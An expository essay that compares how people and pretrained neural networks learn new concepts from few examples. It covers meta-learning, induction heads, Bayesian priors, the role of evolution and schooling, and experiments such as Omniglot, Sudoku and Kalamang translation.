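In 2001, Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues used ordinary training as the outer loop. They trained a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next, on examples from many mathematical functions. After they froze its weights, the network could still learn a new function from a few dozen examples, because its activations (the changing signals inside it) stored information about those examples.

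In 2016, the group that developed RL² and a group led by Jane Wang at DeepMind extended this to reinforcement learning. Both trained a recurrent network on many related tasks, with its latest action and reward as inputs. Wang's group included a version of Harlow's monkey experiment. After enough pairs of objects, the network needed only one try to learn which object in a new pair was rewarded, without any change to its weights. *Modelling cognitive flexibility with deep neural networks* describes such training as giving a network a prior over tasks.

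*Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* explains where that prior comes from, using coins with different biases. Suppose half the coins in training land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. A network that must always give the same prediction does best by giving heads a probability of 50%, but one that can remember the flips should predict 82% after one head and 89% after two. If the biases were instead spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best predictions would be 67% and 75%. These predictions match Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence arrives. The network learns the starting probabilities from the mix of training tasks, without anyone programming them in, because predictions based on that mix give the lowest average error.

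### How language models came to learn from the prompt

Nobody set out to give language models an inner loop, but ordinary text contains many small learning problems. A novel introduces a character's name and keeps using it, and a table sets up a format and repeats it. A model that picks up the name or the format early in the document predicts the rest better.

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested which features of the training data lead a transformer to learn in context. They showed a network eight handwritten characters with their labels, then asked for the label of a ninth. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could succeed by memorising. To test in-context learning, they used two new characters with randomly assigned labels, so the network could label them correctly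 only by using the examples it had just been shown.

In-context learning was stronger when training sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character the network had to label had already appeared several times in the same sequence. It also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and when a character's label could change from one sequence to the next. All these changes make memorising harder or less useful. With these changes alone, the networks got better at in-context learning only by getting worse at remembering the trained characters. They could do both when a few characters were very common and most were rare, roughly as words are in a natural language.

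Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, acquired the ability from this data, but recurrent networks of the same size didn't. Recurrent networks can learn this way when researchers design the training for it, as with the networks of 2001 and 2016. Transformers seem to depend less on such deliberate design.

At each token, an attention head in a transformer compares that token with earlier ones and copies information from those that match best. *What Survives the Reset* (Fittschen, Messner and colleagues, 2026) describes how two kinds of head combine into an induction circuit, which continues repeated patterns. In the sequence A B C A B, a "previous-token" head marks each token with the one before it, so C carries the information that it followed B. At the second B, an "induction" head in a later layer matches B to C, the token marked as following B, and copies C into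 the prediction. The circuit doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so if a story mentions Captain Zorvat once, the model can complete the next "Captain" with "Zorvat", although the name never appeared in its training data.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that induction heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning sharply improves. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that induction heads form sooner when models train on highly repetitive text, mostly LaTeX and XML code, and that strengthening these heads improves in-context learning. Other parts of the network also contribute. In the eight small models that *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined, removing the strongest induction head impaired copying from the prompt, but removing the non-attention part of the same layer did comparable or greater damage.

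Another account, which *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) traces to a 2023 study by Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, is that the model carries out a form of gradient descent inside its activations. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts weights during training. Suppose a prompt contains pairs (x_i, y_i) that follow some linear rule y = w·x. Starting from w = 0, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size η, gives

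w = η Σ y_i x_i

and so the prediction for a new input x is

η Σ y_i (x_i · x)

A simplified attention head can compute exactly this. It compares x with each earlier x_i and adds up the y_i, weighting each by how well its x_i matches x. A stack of such layers can take several steps.

That proves what a transformer can do on simple problems, but language models may do something else. Lingfeng Shen and colleagues found that the two processes respond differently to the order of the examples in a real language model. The Bayesian account has a similar difficulty. In 2024, Fabian Falck, Ziyu Wang and Chris Holmes found that language models' predictions violate a consistency condition that every Bayesian learner of such data satisfies. Both accounts probably describe ideals that language models only approximate. Both can be partly right, because the Bayesian account concerns which predictions are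 best and the other concerns how a network might compute them.

### How much text the ability takes

Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing the BabyLM models by prompting them without examples or fine-tuning, which would have taken less computation. They concluded that 100 million words were too few for robust in-context learning. They cite a 2022 study by Catherine Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, some 20 to 40 times the BabyLM limit.

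That figure isn't a general threshold. Fittschen and colleagues trained a network of 127 million weights, starting from random values, and it formed induction heads after 15 to 30 million words, an amount a child may hear by age five. So induction heads can appear well within the BabyLM limit. If the BabyLM models had them too, their trouble with prompts must have another cause. Induction heads copy what followed a token last time, which is much simpler than working out from a prompt that the task is to judge whether one sentence implies another.

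### Installing a prior cheaply

If much of pretraining only builds a good starting state, researchers should be able to build one with less text. McCoy and Griffiths (2023) used the two loops directly in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They wrote a program that generates artificial languages, favouring those with short definitions, such as the language made up of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. In each round, they trained a copy of the network on a few strings from a new language and tested it on more strings from the same language. Then they adjusted the original network's starting weights so that the next copy would learn that language better.

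On 56 languages held back for testing, the prepared network learned nearly as efficiently as a Bayesian program built for such languages. A network with random starting weights needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian program to reach the same score. The prepared network could also train on 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to children, far too much for the Bayesian program to handle. It learned some aspects of English, such as recursion (phrases nested inside phrases), better than a network with random starting weights.

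Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, object that this gives the network good starting weights but not a prior. A Bayesian prior penalizes complicated hypotheses throughout learning, while these weights affect only where learning starts. When they extended the training on each language, the network's error on new strings rose. They also tested it on strings with some number of As followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 training strings, it scored perfectly on the original test, which used only the 25 most frequent strings. But it could judge where a string should end only up to 38 As, whereas the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any length.

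A good starting point reduces the number of examples a learner needs, so it still matters in the comparison with people. The objection does suggest that the form of the inheritance matters, because training can overwrite starting weights but normally leaves an architecture or a learning rule in place.

In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained a network to learn from examples in its input. Each round used a new miniature language, in which "dax" might mean a red circle and "fep" might mean "three times", so that "dax fep" meant three red circles. The network did about as well on new combinations as people, who got roughly 80% right. Well and colleagues cite this work as a case where meta-learning had trouble with longer sequences.

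In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) first trained full language models on data that contains no language. The data came from cellular automata, which are grids of cells in which each cell changes according to its neighbours. Every training sequence followed a different random rule, so the model had to work out the rule from the earlier grids to predict the later ones. The models trained on 164 million tokens of this data before moving to ordinary text. Their final perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, was up to 6% lower than that of models without this preparation. They also reached the other models' final perplexity up to 1.6 times faster.

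In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced a 5.4% gain from training on cellular automata first, but the gain disappeared when they chose smaller random values for one set of starting weights. That change improved the model trained only on text by 9%. With the best starting weights, synthetic data still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text to learn from, but not when it had a billion. Training on text with the same computation was always at least as good for predicting text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

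Fittschen and colleagues explain why one such head start fades. They trained a network on 100 million words of English, replaced everything tied to its vocabulary, and trained it on new English text. After 30 million words its perplexity was 71, compared with 88 for a network that started from random weights. Copying only the first layer and the six heads of the induction circuit into a random network gave 79% of this gain. A circuit the researchers built by hand, which encoded nothing about English, gave all of it. But the advantage shrank once the network that started from random weights formed its own circuit, and after 100 million words it was about 4%.

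Evolution could plausibly supply an induction circuit, since it is useful in any language and follows a short rule. But a network without one needs at most 30 million words to learn it. Inheriting the circuit would therefore save at most 30 million words, which is too few to explain why a person manages with 200 million words or fewer when a language model trains on trillions.

Researchers have also used simulated evolution as the outer loop. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, each network trained briefly, and the ones that did best afterward passed on the weights they had before training, with random changes, to the next generation. After 4,000 generations, the networks still couldn't match items with their attributes before training, but they learned to do so in 148 passes through the data instead of 1,597.

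The journal's reviewers doubted how much we can learn about evolution from this. One found it implausible that a genome could carry every weight, and asked for a comparison with networks that alternated brief training with random noise. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the gain came from selection. The networks also evolved on the same task they were tested on, while real evolution prepares an animal for many tasks. *Complex computation from developmental priors* avoids the need for a genome to carry every weight by evolving compact wiring rules instead. It selects the rules whose networks perform well after a few steps of training.

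### What each outer loop passes on

Amodei described to Patel a spectrum that runs from evolution through long-term and short-term human learning to immediate reaction. He put pretraining between evolution and human learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. As an example of what pretraining produces, he recalled giving GPT-2, an early language model, a list of house sizes and prices. It continued the pattern, roughly fitting a line, although it had never seen those numbers.

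Patel replied that if pretraining has already produced a learner of this kind, companies shouldn't need to build special training environments to teach models to use Slack or a web browser. Amodei answered that companies build these environments to develop general ability, as they did with broad pretraining text, and not to cover every skill separately.

Sutskever told Patel that he doesn't think pretraining has a human analogue. He agreed that it is meant to do what childhood and evolution both do for humans. But he said that a 15-year-old, who has seen a tiny fraction of the data and knows far less than a model, seems to know those things more deeply and doesn't make the model's mistakes. In his view, treating pretraining as evolution would explain the difference in the amount of data, but not the differences in depth of knowledge and in mistakes.

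A more specific objection comes from AI researcher Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), which argues that human history doesn't foretell a sudden leap in AI. His reasoning also applies here. A brain that makes two updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. When the animal dies, everything it learned is lost, apart from slight changes that selection makes to the genome. In gradient training, by contrast, each update builds on the ones before.

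Like evolution, pretraining has an inner loop of temporary learning, because what a model picks up from a document disappears from its activations when the document ends. But the outer loop, which updates the weights, uses much more informative feedback than natural selection does, because the error on every token can be used to calculate how to adjust every weight.

| Outer loop | What guides it | What the next learner receives |
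|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | How many offspring survive | A genome of at most 764 megabytes, from which a brain grows |
| Culture | What people choose to teach, write down and copy | Better data to learn from, such as speech, books and tools |
| A person's earlier learning | A lifetime of experience | A trained brain, for that person only |
| Pretraining | The error on each token | Every weight, copied exactly |

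Pope argues that what people learn is lost when they die, except for what culture passes on. He estimates that even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns survives, culture accumulates information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. Children get this information from what they hear and read, and language models get it from their training text, most of which people wrote.

The genome is too small for pretraining to correspond to evolution alone. The weights of Llama 4 Scout take up almost 300 times the genome's maximum storage capacity, and they store facts about tax law and organic chemistry that no child is born knowing. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (Keesing and Stork, 1990) describes genes as setting the coarse features of a nervous system, which experience then refines with more information than genes could represent. Much of a training corpus supplies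 that kind of detail, so it corresponds to a person's schooling and reading rather than to their evolution.

People get better at learning through experience as well as through evolution. Poli, Ghilardi and colleagues (2023) tracked where babies looked during a learning task and found that they used earlier experience to learn better within a single session (*Eight-Month-Old Infants Meta-Learn by Downweighting Irrelevant Evidence*). Childhood practice at learning could therefore explain a good deal of why adults learn quickly, and the lifetime count already includes that practice.

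Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich pretrained a network on random programs, which gave it a way of learning and almost no facts. That makes their pretraining more like evolution than a chatbot's pretraining is. In an ordinary language model, the same weights hold both the way of learning and the facts, and nobody knows how many of its trillions of training tokens went into each.

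## Does fast learning of mathematics and programming rule out evolution as the explanation?

Mathematics and programming are so new that natural selection can't have prepared anyone for them in particular. If people still learn them well, the human advantage may lie in a better way of learning rather than in inherited knowledge. Sutskever put this argument to Patel, and it comes down to four steps:

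1. Evolution can supply detailed priors only for abilities that mattered to our ancestors for millions of years.
2. Mathematics and programming are far too recent to be among them.
3. People nevertheless learn both quickly and reliably.
4. People therefore probably have a better general method of learning than networks do.

Sutskever accepts that evolution may explain other skills. He points out that even squirrels needed good locomotion, so people may have inherited an extraordinary prior for it. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had seen little outside his parents' house, and he accepts that evolution might explain that too. He doubts that it explains language, but his argument relies more on mathematics and programming.

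### Old circuits for new skills

A recent skill can still depend on parts of the brain that evolved long before it. Writing has existed for only a few thousand years, yet Cognition and Culture's *In praise of neuroscience (for once)* reports that written words activate the same small brain region in all good readers, whatever script they use. When surgeons removed this region from a patient with epilepsy, the patient could no longer read. In a lecture published by the Collège de France (2006), the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene noted that arithmetic also has its own regions, which are much the same across cultures.

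Dehaene's explanation is "neuronal recycling", in which a new skill takes over circuits that evolved for an older purpose. When people learn to read, a region on the left side of the brain responds more strongly to written characters, while responses to faces shift towards the right side (see Dehaene, Cohen and colleagues, 2015, a review of studies of people who couldn't read). Dehaene (2009) argues in *Cerebral constraints in reading and arithmetic* that both skills build on brain processes already present in infants and other mammals. Newborns' apparent sensitivity to number could be one of them.

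This shows that the new skills use old circuits, but not how many examples those circuits save. Reading might come to use the same region in everyone simply because that region gets detailed input from the eyes and is well connected to language areas, even if it starts with no useful information about shapes. The ferrets whose auditory cortex learned to process visual input suggest that cortex can take on a function it did not evolve for. And a rough sense of quantity helps much more with counting than with proofs or computer programs.

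Less specific priors might help more. In *Language Acquisition Meets Language Evolution*, Chater and Christiansen (2010) describe what a child has to understand about the physical world, including that objects persist, have weight and affect one another in regular ways. They accept that evolution may have built special mechanisms for vision and movement, but consider one for mathematics highly implausible. Still, a student who expects objects to persist can think of a variable as a box that keeps its contents until someone changes them, and a student who understands causes can follow a program step by step. A student who is good at guessing what other people mean can learn more from a teacher's incomplete example.

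It is uncertain how much of this is inborn and how much children learn, but students have it before their first programming lesson. Priors of this kind aren't about programming, so the fact that programming is recent doesn't count against them.

### Languages that fit their learners

Dehaene said in Scientific American's *Your Brain on Books* that "culture evolved to be learnable by the brain". Chater and Christiansen make a similar claim about language. Children pass on the features of a language that they learn easily, while features that are hard to learn tend to die out. After many generations, the language suits its learners. A child's guess about grammar is likely to be right because earlier children made the same guess. Learning to catch a ball is different because success depends on physics, whatever other children believe.

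Like Sutskever, they doubt that evolution built detailed knowledge of language into the brain. Languages change much faster than genes, so an arbitrary rule of grammar would change before selection could build it in. If selection had built in such rules, populations that spread around the world would have adapted to their own languages, but children seem about equally ready to learn any language.

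In *A biological infrastructure for communication underlies the cultural evolution of languages*, de Ruiter and Levinson (2008) replied to an earlier version of this theory. They asked why other primates don't have complex languages if languages merely adapted to a large primate brain. They agree that an innate universal grammar is implausible, but think people evolved a special ability to communicate. Such an ability would be another inherited prior that contains no particular grammar.

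If languages have adapted to their learners, fast language learning is weak evidence that people have a better general learning method. A network with different biases has to learn from data what a child would guess. Any comparison that uses human language therefore favours people to some extent.

The same may be true of mathematical notation and programming languages, because people designed them for other people to read. But 91 is not prime, however many people guess that it is. The theory therefore explains why people easily learn mathematical notation better than it explains how they learn to get the right answer.

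### The hours behind school mathematics

Sutskever's claim that people learn mathematics and programming quickly is open to doubt once we count the hours of teaching. Students in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, average 4,560 hours of compulsory teaching in primary school and 3,082 in lower secondary school (OECD's *How much time do students spend in the classroom?*). Reading, writing and mathematics take up 41% of the primary hours and 27% of the lower secondary hours, or about 2,700 hours in total. If half of that is mathematics, a student has had about 1,350 hours of it by about age 15, not counting homework.

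That is far more than a handful of examples, but still little data compared with what a language model is trained on. A teacher who talked without a break for 1,350 hours, at 150 words a minute, would say about 12 million words. Human learning therefore looks slower than Sutskever suggests once schooling is counted, but it still uses far less data than pretraining.

Many students also fail to learn the material. Voronoi's *Trend* (2026) reports that in PISA 2025, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds, one in five students performed at a low level in mathematics, reading and science combined, up from 16% in 2022. The share who do badly in mathematics alone must be at least as high. More than a third of students didn't reach the relevant level in computational problem solving, according to the OECD finding quoted in Downes's *PISA 2025* (2026). Bad teaching or boredom could explain many of these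 failures, so they don't measure sample efficiency, but they make it hard to claim that people in general learn such subjects reliably.

Students can learn quickly when a course divides mathematics into small skills and corrects each answer immediately. In 2023, Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues analysed records from nearly 7,000 students who used educational software. The typical student got 65% of answers right on first meeting a skill and needed about seven practice attempts to reach 80%. Students at the 75th percentile of initial knowledge needed about four attempts, while those at the 25th percentile needed 13. Learning speed seemed to matter much less, as students at the 25th and 75th percentiles of speed differed by only about one attempt.

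Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, found that the result on speed depended on how many practice attempts were analyzed. When they used only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated variation in learning speed more than doubled in the typical dataset, while the variation in starting knowledge stayed about the same. So it's uncertain whether students learn at similar rates. They clearly start with very different amounts of knowledge, and a count of practice attempts leaves out whatever caused those differences.

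### What teaching passes on

A schoolchild can learn in a few months what took mathematicians centuries to work out, because other people have already made the discoveries and put them in a sensible order. This cultural inheritance reaches the child as speech, writing and demonstrations, so the lifetime count already includes it. But a count of examples can badly understate how much a single sentence of explanation can teach. The mushroom forager, for instance, would need 118 fewer examples after one remark about the three families.

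Language models also inherit culture through their pretraining text, which Sutskever describes as "the whole world as projected by people onto text". It includes textbooks, worked solutions and programs with comments that explain each step. Models receive far more of this cultural inheritance than people do, so it can't be the whole reason people need less data.

People may receive the material in a more useful form than models do. A teacher can choose the next exercise to suit the student and explain a mistake as soon as it happens, whereas a model in pretraining gets the textbook mixed in with the rest of its training data. The order of the material may not be the important part, since the BabyLM teams mostly gained nothing from sorting their text from easy to hard. However, reordering a fixed text can't provide a reply to a student's own mistake.

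### Ability and learning speed

Patel pointed out to Sutskever that models were already better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and asked whether they were also better at learning. Sutskever distinguishes skill from learning ability by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks models resemble the first. Patel suggested that pretraining might already give a model the equivalent of 10,000 hours of practice.

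The models have since become much better at mathematics. By late 2026, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem, and solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult problems. A model can't copy a new proof from its training text, so these results are evidence against the idea that models only recall solutions they have seen. They don't show how much data the models needed to become so capable.

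### People and networks with the same puzzles

A fairer comparison would give people and networks the same lessons in something new to both. Nam and McClelland (2021), in *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, came close with a technique from Sudoku. In Sudoku, each row, column and 3×3 box must contain every digit from 1 to 9 once. The task was to find the digit that had to go in a marked cell because it couldn't go anywhere else in that row or column.

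Researchers recruited 271 people with little or no experience of Sudoku. Each participant worked through one example in a tutorial, then tried 25 practice puzzles and got an explanation after every mistake. Only 88 learned to solve the puzzles consistently. About half of those 88 seem to have had a working method by the third practice puzzle, and over 90% by the tenth. The researchers also trained neural networks, starting from random weights, on puzzles with the same restrictions. They gave the networks the correct answers but no explanations.

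| Learner | Different practice puzzles | Total presentations | Puzzles with unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 88 successful people | 25, plus the tutorial | 25, plus the tutorial | Over 85% correct from the start |
| Network that treats all positions alike | 300 | Tens of thousands | None solved |
| Network that treats all positions and digits alike | 25 | 40,000 | Nearly all solved |

So a network given the right prior, that the digits are interchangeable, needed no more puzzles than people did, although it had to go over each one about 1,600 times. People already seemed to know the digits were interchangeable, perhaps from school. The 40 participants who had taken neither algebra nor geometry in high school all failed to learn the technique. They may also have differed in other ways, but algebra does teach people to reason about a symbol regardless of which number it stands for.

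The Sudoku networks had no pretraining, so they had nothing like the participants' schooling. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) tested pretrained language models instead, on 112 invented rules. One rule might define "wudsy" objects as those that are blue or small but not both, and another as those with the same shape as a yellow object. People labelled pictures of the objects a few at a time and then saw the right answers. The models got the same objects and answers as text in the prompt, and their weights did not change.

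People labelled 77% of the objects correctly over the whole task. Gemma-7B, a small model from Google, scored 80%, and GPT-4 scored 76%. Both models were old by 2026, yet they learned the rules from about as many examples as people did. But the rules used familiar colours, shapes and sizes, and each took only about 75 objects to teach, so the result may not extend to a subject as large as algebra. A better test would be to teach adults and a pretrained model an invented programming language from the same manual, then count how many exercises each needed before they could write working programs.

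### What evolution could still explain

Sutskever's argument is convincing against inherited knowledge of specific subjects. Nobody is born knowing algebra or the syntax of a programming language, and there was neither the time nor the selection pressure for such knowledge to evolve. But the Sudoku networks show how much a very general assumption can reduce the training data needed. A tendency to expect a rule to hold when the symbols change would help with algebra, programming and grammar, and it could be much older than any of them. This tendency may be learned at school, inherited, or inherited in part and strengthened at school.

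A preference for simple rules is another candidate. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026), LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues studied wrong answers to puzzles in which people had to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. They used a language model to search for short programs that gave the same wrong answers. On the puzzles with hand-written solutions, these programs were on average 19% shorter than the correct ones, compared with 5% when the same search aimed for the right answer. So people often adopted a rule that was too simple. The AI models in the study also oversimplified, so this preference alone probably doesn't set people apart, and a learner can acquire it without human evolution.

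If people have a better general method of learning, it most likely evolved, because the brain's learning rules and overall architecture come largely from the genome, which is large enough to encode them. Sutskever's argument therefore makes detailed inherited knowledge an unlikely explanation, but people may still have inherited a better way to learn. He regards human learning as proof that such a method exists, though he allows that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which could make the method harder to reproduce.

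## Who learns a new concept from fewer examples, an adult or a pretrained model?

If people inherited a better general way to learn, an adult should need fewer examples than a pretrained model to learn the same new concept. The comparison can mislead if the model's training data already contained the "new" concept, or if people do badly because their attention or memory fails.

### How three examples narrow the meaning of a word

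In 1978, the psychologists Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett reported an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds were introduced in passing to a new colour word, "chromium". A teacher pointed to two trays, one olive green and one in a familiar colour, and asked the child for the chromium one, not the other. About a week later, many of the children remembered something about the word from that single request, though often only that it named a colour. Psychologists call this quick, partial learning fast mapping.

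One example usually leaves open how far a word extends. A child who hears "fep" while an adult points at a toy Dalmatian could take it to mean Dalmatians, dogs or animals. In 2007, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum treated the choice as Bayesian inference. For every meaning that fits the examples,

P(h | X) ∝ P(h) × (1 / |h|)^n

Here h is a candidate meaning, P(h) is how likely the learner thinks h is before seeing the examples, |h| is the number of things h covers, and n is the number of examples in X. The factor 1/|h| comes from assuming that the speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers.

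Suppose a box holds 50 toy animals, including 20 dogs, five of which are Dalmatians. The starting probabilities in the table are invented, and the learner starts out considering "dog" most likely.

| Meaning of "fep" | Toys it covers | Before any example | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalmatian | 5 | 10% | 36% | 91% |
| Dog | 20 | 60% | 54% | 9% |
| Animal | 50 | 30% | 11% | 0.3% |

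After one Dalmatian, "dog" is still the best guess at the word's meaning. But a speaker who meant "dog" would be unlikely to pick three Dalmatians in a row. Each Dalmatian favours the meaning "Dalmatian" over "dog" by four to one, so three favour it by 64 to one. Xu and Tenenbaum found a similar shift in adults and preschool children, who extended a word less widely after three Dalmatians than after one.

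The mushroom forager kept every rule that fitted the answers, so she would have learned no more from three Dalmatians than from one. The learner here benefits from an assumption about how people choose examples, and from already having the categories "dog" and "animal".

*Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bazigaran and Sohn, 2025) used the same kind of Bayesian model to compare people with OpenAI's o1-mini. Each learner saw between one and four numbers and judged which other numbers up to 100 belonged to the same concept. Given a single number, people extended the concept to nearby numbers or to others that shared a rule, such as multiples of five. The language model rarely went beyond the number it had seen. With four examples, it came about as close to the Bayesian predictions as people did.

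This is weak evidence that people need fewer examples. There is no right answer after only one number, so declining to extend the concept may be caution. Using the Bayesian model as the standard also favoured people, since earlier work had already shown that it described them well. o1-mini also dates from 2024, long before the current models.

### Omniglot

In 2015, Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum released Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In its main test, the learner sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawings from the same alphabet. Random guesses would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, and might have done better if they had answered more slowly and been rewarded for accuracy.

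The models were first trained on other alphabets. The team's own program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as instructions for drawing it, built from pen strokes and the ways they join. It learned about strokes from recordings of people drawing the training characters. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) compares its errors with those of two neural networks.

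| Learner | Error after practice on 30 alphabets | Error after practice on 5 alphabets |
|---|---|---|
| BPL | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Simple convolutional network | 13.5% | 23.2% |
| Prototypical network (meta-learning) | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |

The prototypical network trains on thousands of small one-example problems, so its practice closely resembles the test. Its developers had reported a 4.0% error on an easier version of the task, in which the 20 characters came from different alphabets and were easier to tell apart. They had also quadrupled the number of practice characters by adding rotated copies. By 2019, another network had cut the error on the original test to 1.5%, using rotated characters and artificially distorted images.

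Most people know only one or a few alphabets, so Lake and colleagues consider five a more realistic number for training. With that much training, the prototypical network made over six times as many errors as people. But the people had been looking at and drawing shapes since childhood, while the networks started with random weights and saw only characters. BPL's designers built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, and its low error shows how much a suitable prior can reduce the data a learner needs.

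Networks have since nearly solved the common forms of the classification task. *OmniPrint* (Sun, Tu and Guyon, 2022) describes recent methods as almost perfect on it and offers a harder replacement. *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (2021) points out that most published results are for the easier version, in which the characters come from different alphabets.

Classification was only one of five tasks. The others were to work out how someone had drawn a character, draw new examples of it, invent characters that would suit a given alphabet, and invent characters freely. Judges who tried to tell BPL's new examples from people's were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. As of 2019, nobody had built a neural network that attempted all five.

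### Pretrained networks and new categories of object

OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, started with far more experience than the Omniglot networks. In 2021, its developers asked five people to sort photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. With no examples, the people got 54% right on average, while CLIP got 93.5%. One example photograph of each breed raised the people's average to 76%, and a second did not change it.

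The breeds were hardly new to CLIP, because captions on the web often name them, so the gain from examples is a more revealing comparison. The people improved by 22 points after seeing 37 photographs, mostly on animals they had been unsure about. CLIP's developers tried to teach it from examples by training a readout on labelled images. Averaged over many datasets, the readout needed about four images per category to match CLIP's performance from the category's name alone. The readout was trained without the names, whereas people combined the photograph with what they already knew about the breed. The people therefore used the examples better, but the problem may be this way of teaching CLIP and not the network.

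In *Comparing Supervised Learning Dynamics*, Huber, Mast and Wichmann (2024) avoided familiar categories by generating three families of lumpy objects, called Lauz, Puns and Eulf, with software that imitates embryonic growth and evolution. People and networks went through the same 36 labelled images six times to learn to tell the families apart. After each round, they classified 51 new images without feedback. All six networks had already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, and their weights changed as they learned the new families.

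| Learner | Correct on the 36 training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| People | 79% | 75% |
| Three older networks | 92% | 75% |
| Three newer networks | 96% | 83% |

The networks' scores are averages of their best rounds, because some networks got worse on new images towards the end. Even so, both people and networks scored clearly above chance on new images by the second round, and Huber and colleagues conclude that the networks used data about as efficiently as people.

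They also found a "generalisation lag". People did equally well on training images and new ones throughout, differing by an average of 0.2 percentage points. The networks were between 5 and 26 points better on the training images, so they seemed to learn those images first and the general category later. However, a learner with a better memory for particular pictures would show the same difference even if it learned the category just as fast. The newer networks, for instance, ended up more accurate than people on new images too.

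The human results come from only seven of the 12 participants. The researchers excluded one who seemed to know the categories from the start and four who showed no clear learning, which probably raised the human average. Showing each image for only 300 milliseconds before replacing it with a patch of noise probably lowered it.

### The same 240 trials

Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, had 207 participants learn to sort drawings of bugs into good and bad, with feedback after each of 240 trials. The bugs differed in wings, antennae and body pattern, which gave eight kinds. Sorting by one feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six kinds and the wrong answer for the other two. For each participant, the researchers trained a small network on the same bugs in the same order.

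| Order of training | People who learned the rule and its exceptions | Networks that did |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed throughout | 44% | 41% |
| Exceptions added gradually | 65% | 51% |
| Exceptions removed gradually | 19% | 29% |

The adults and the models usually learned the simple rule first, and initially did worse than chance on the exceptions. Both did best when the exceptions were introduced gradually, whereas most BabyLM teams gained nothing from ordering their training data from easy to hard.

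The researchers tuned the networks to imitate people, so the similar scores don't show that the two are equally efficient. They chose the learning rate and the amount of internal noise that best matched human accuracy, and had the networks answer at random on some trials. Without these handicaps, the networks might have learned faster. The networks also received the three features as numbers, while people had to notice them in a picture. The experiment still shows that a network with random initial weights can learn a small task in as few trials as people need, if its input already separates the relevant features.

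In a second experiment, 1,027 people first learned to sort a different set of bugs, some by one feature and others by combining two. The gradual order then helped more with exceptions for people who had used only one feature, and networks showed the same pattern. Rubruck and colleagues think that learning to ignore a feature makes it harder to notice later that the feature matters. Earlier experience can therefore slow learning as well as speed it up.

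### A language from one book

In 2024, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested learning on a much larger subject, Kalamang, a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers. They gave language models a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences, then asked them to translate new sentences. A linguist did the same task with the same materials. The researchers scored the translations with chrF, which measures from 0 to 100 how well short strings of letters match those in a reference translation. When translating into Kalamang, the linguist scored 57.0 and the best model scored 45.8. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could fit the entire grammar book in its prompt, later scored 59.1.

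The models show little sign of having already known Kalamang. In *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (Shaw, Mee and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4.1 scored 17 with no materials and 58 with them. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the newer GPT-5.2 scored only 12 without the book, on chrF++, a variant of the measure that also compares whole words.

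Researchers disagree about which parts of the book the models used. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) separated the book's grammar explanations from its translated example sentences. They gave different parts to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a smaller model, and scored its translations with chrF++.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate words | Into Kalamang | Into English |
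|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Examples with word-by-word analyses | 23,000 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

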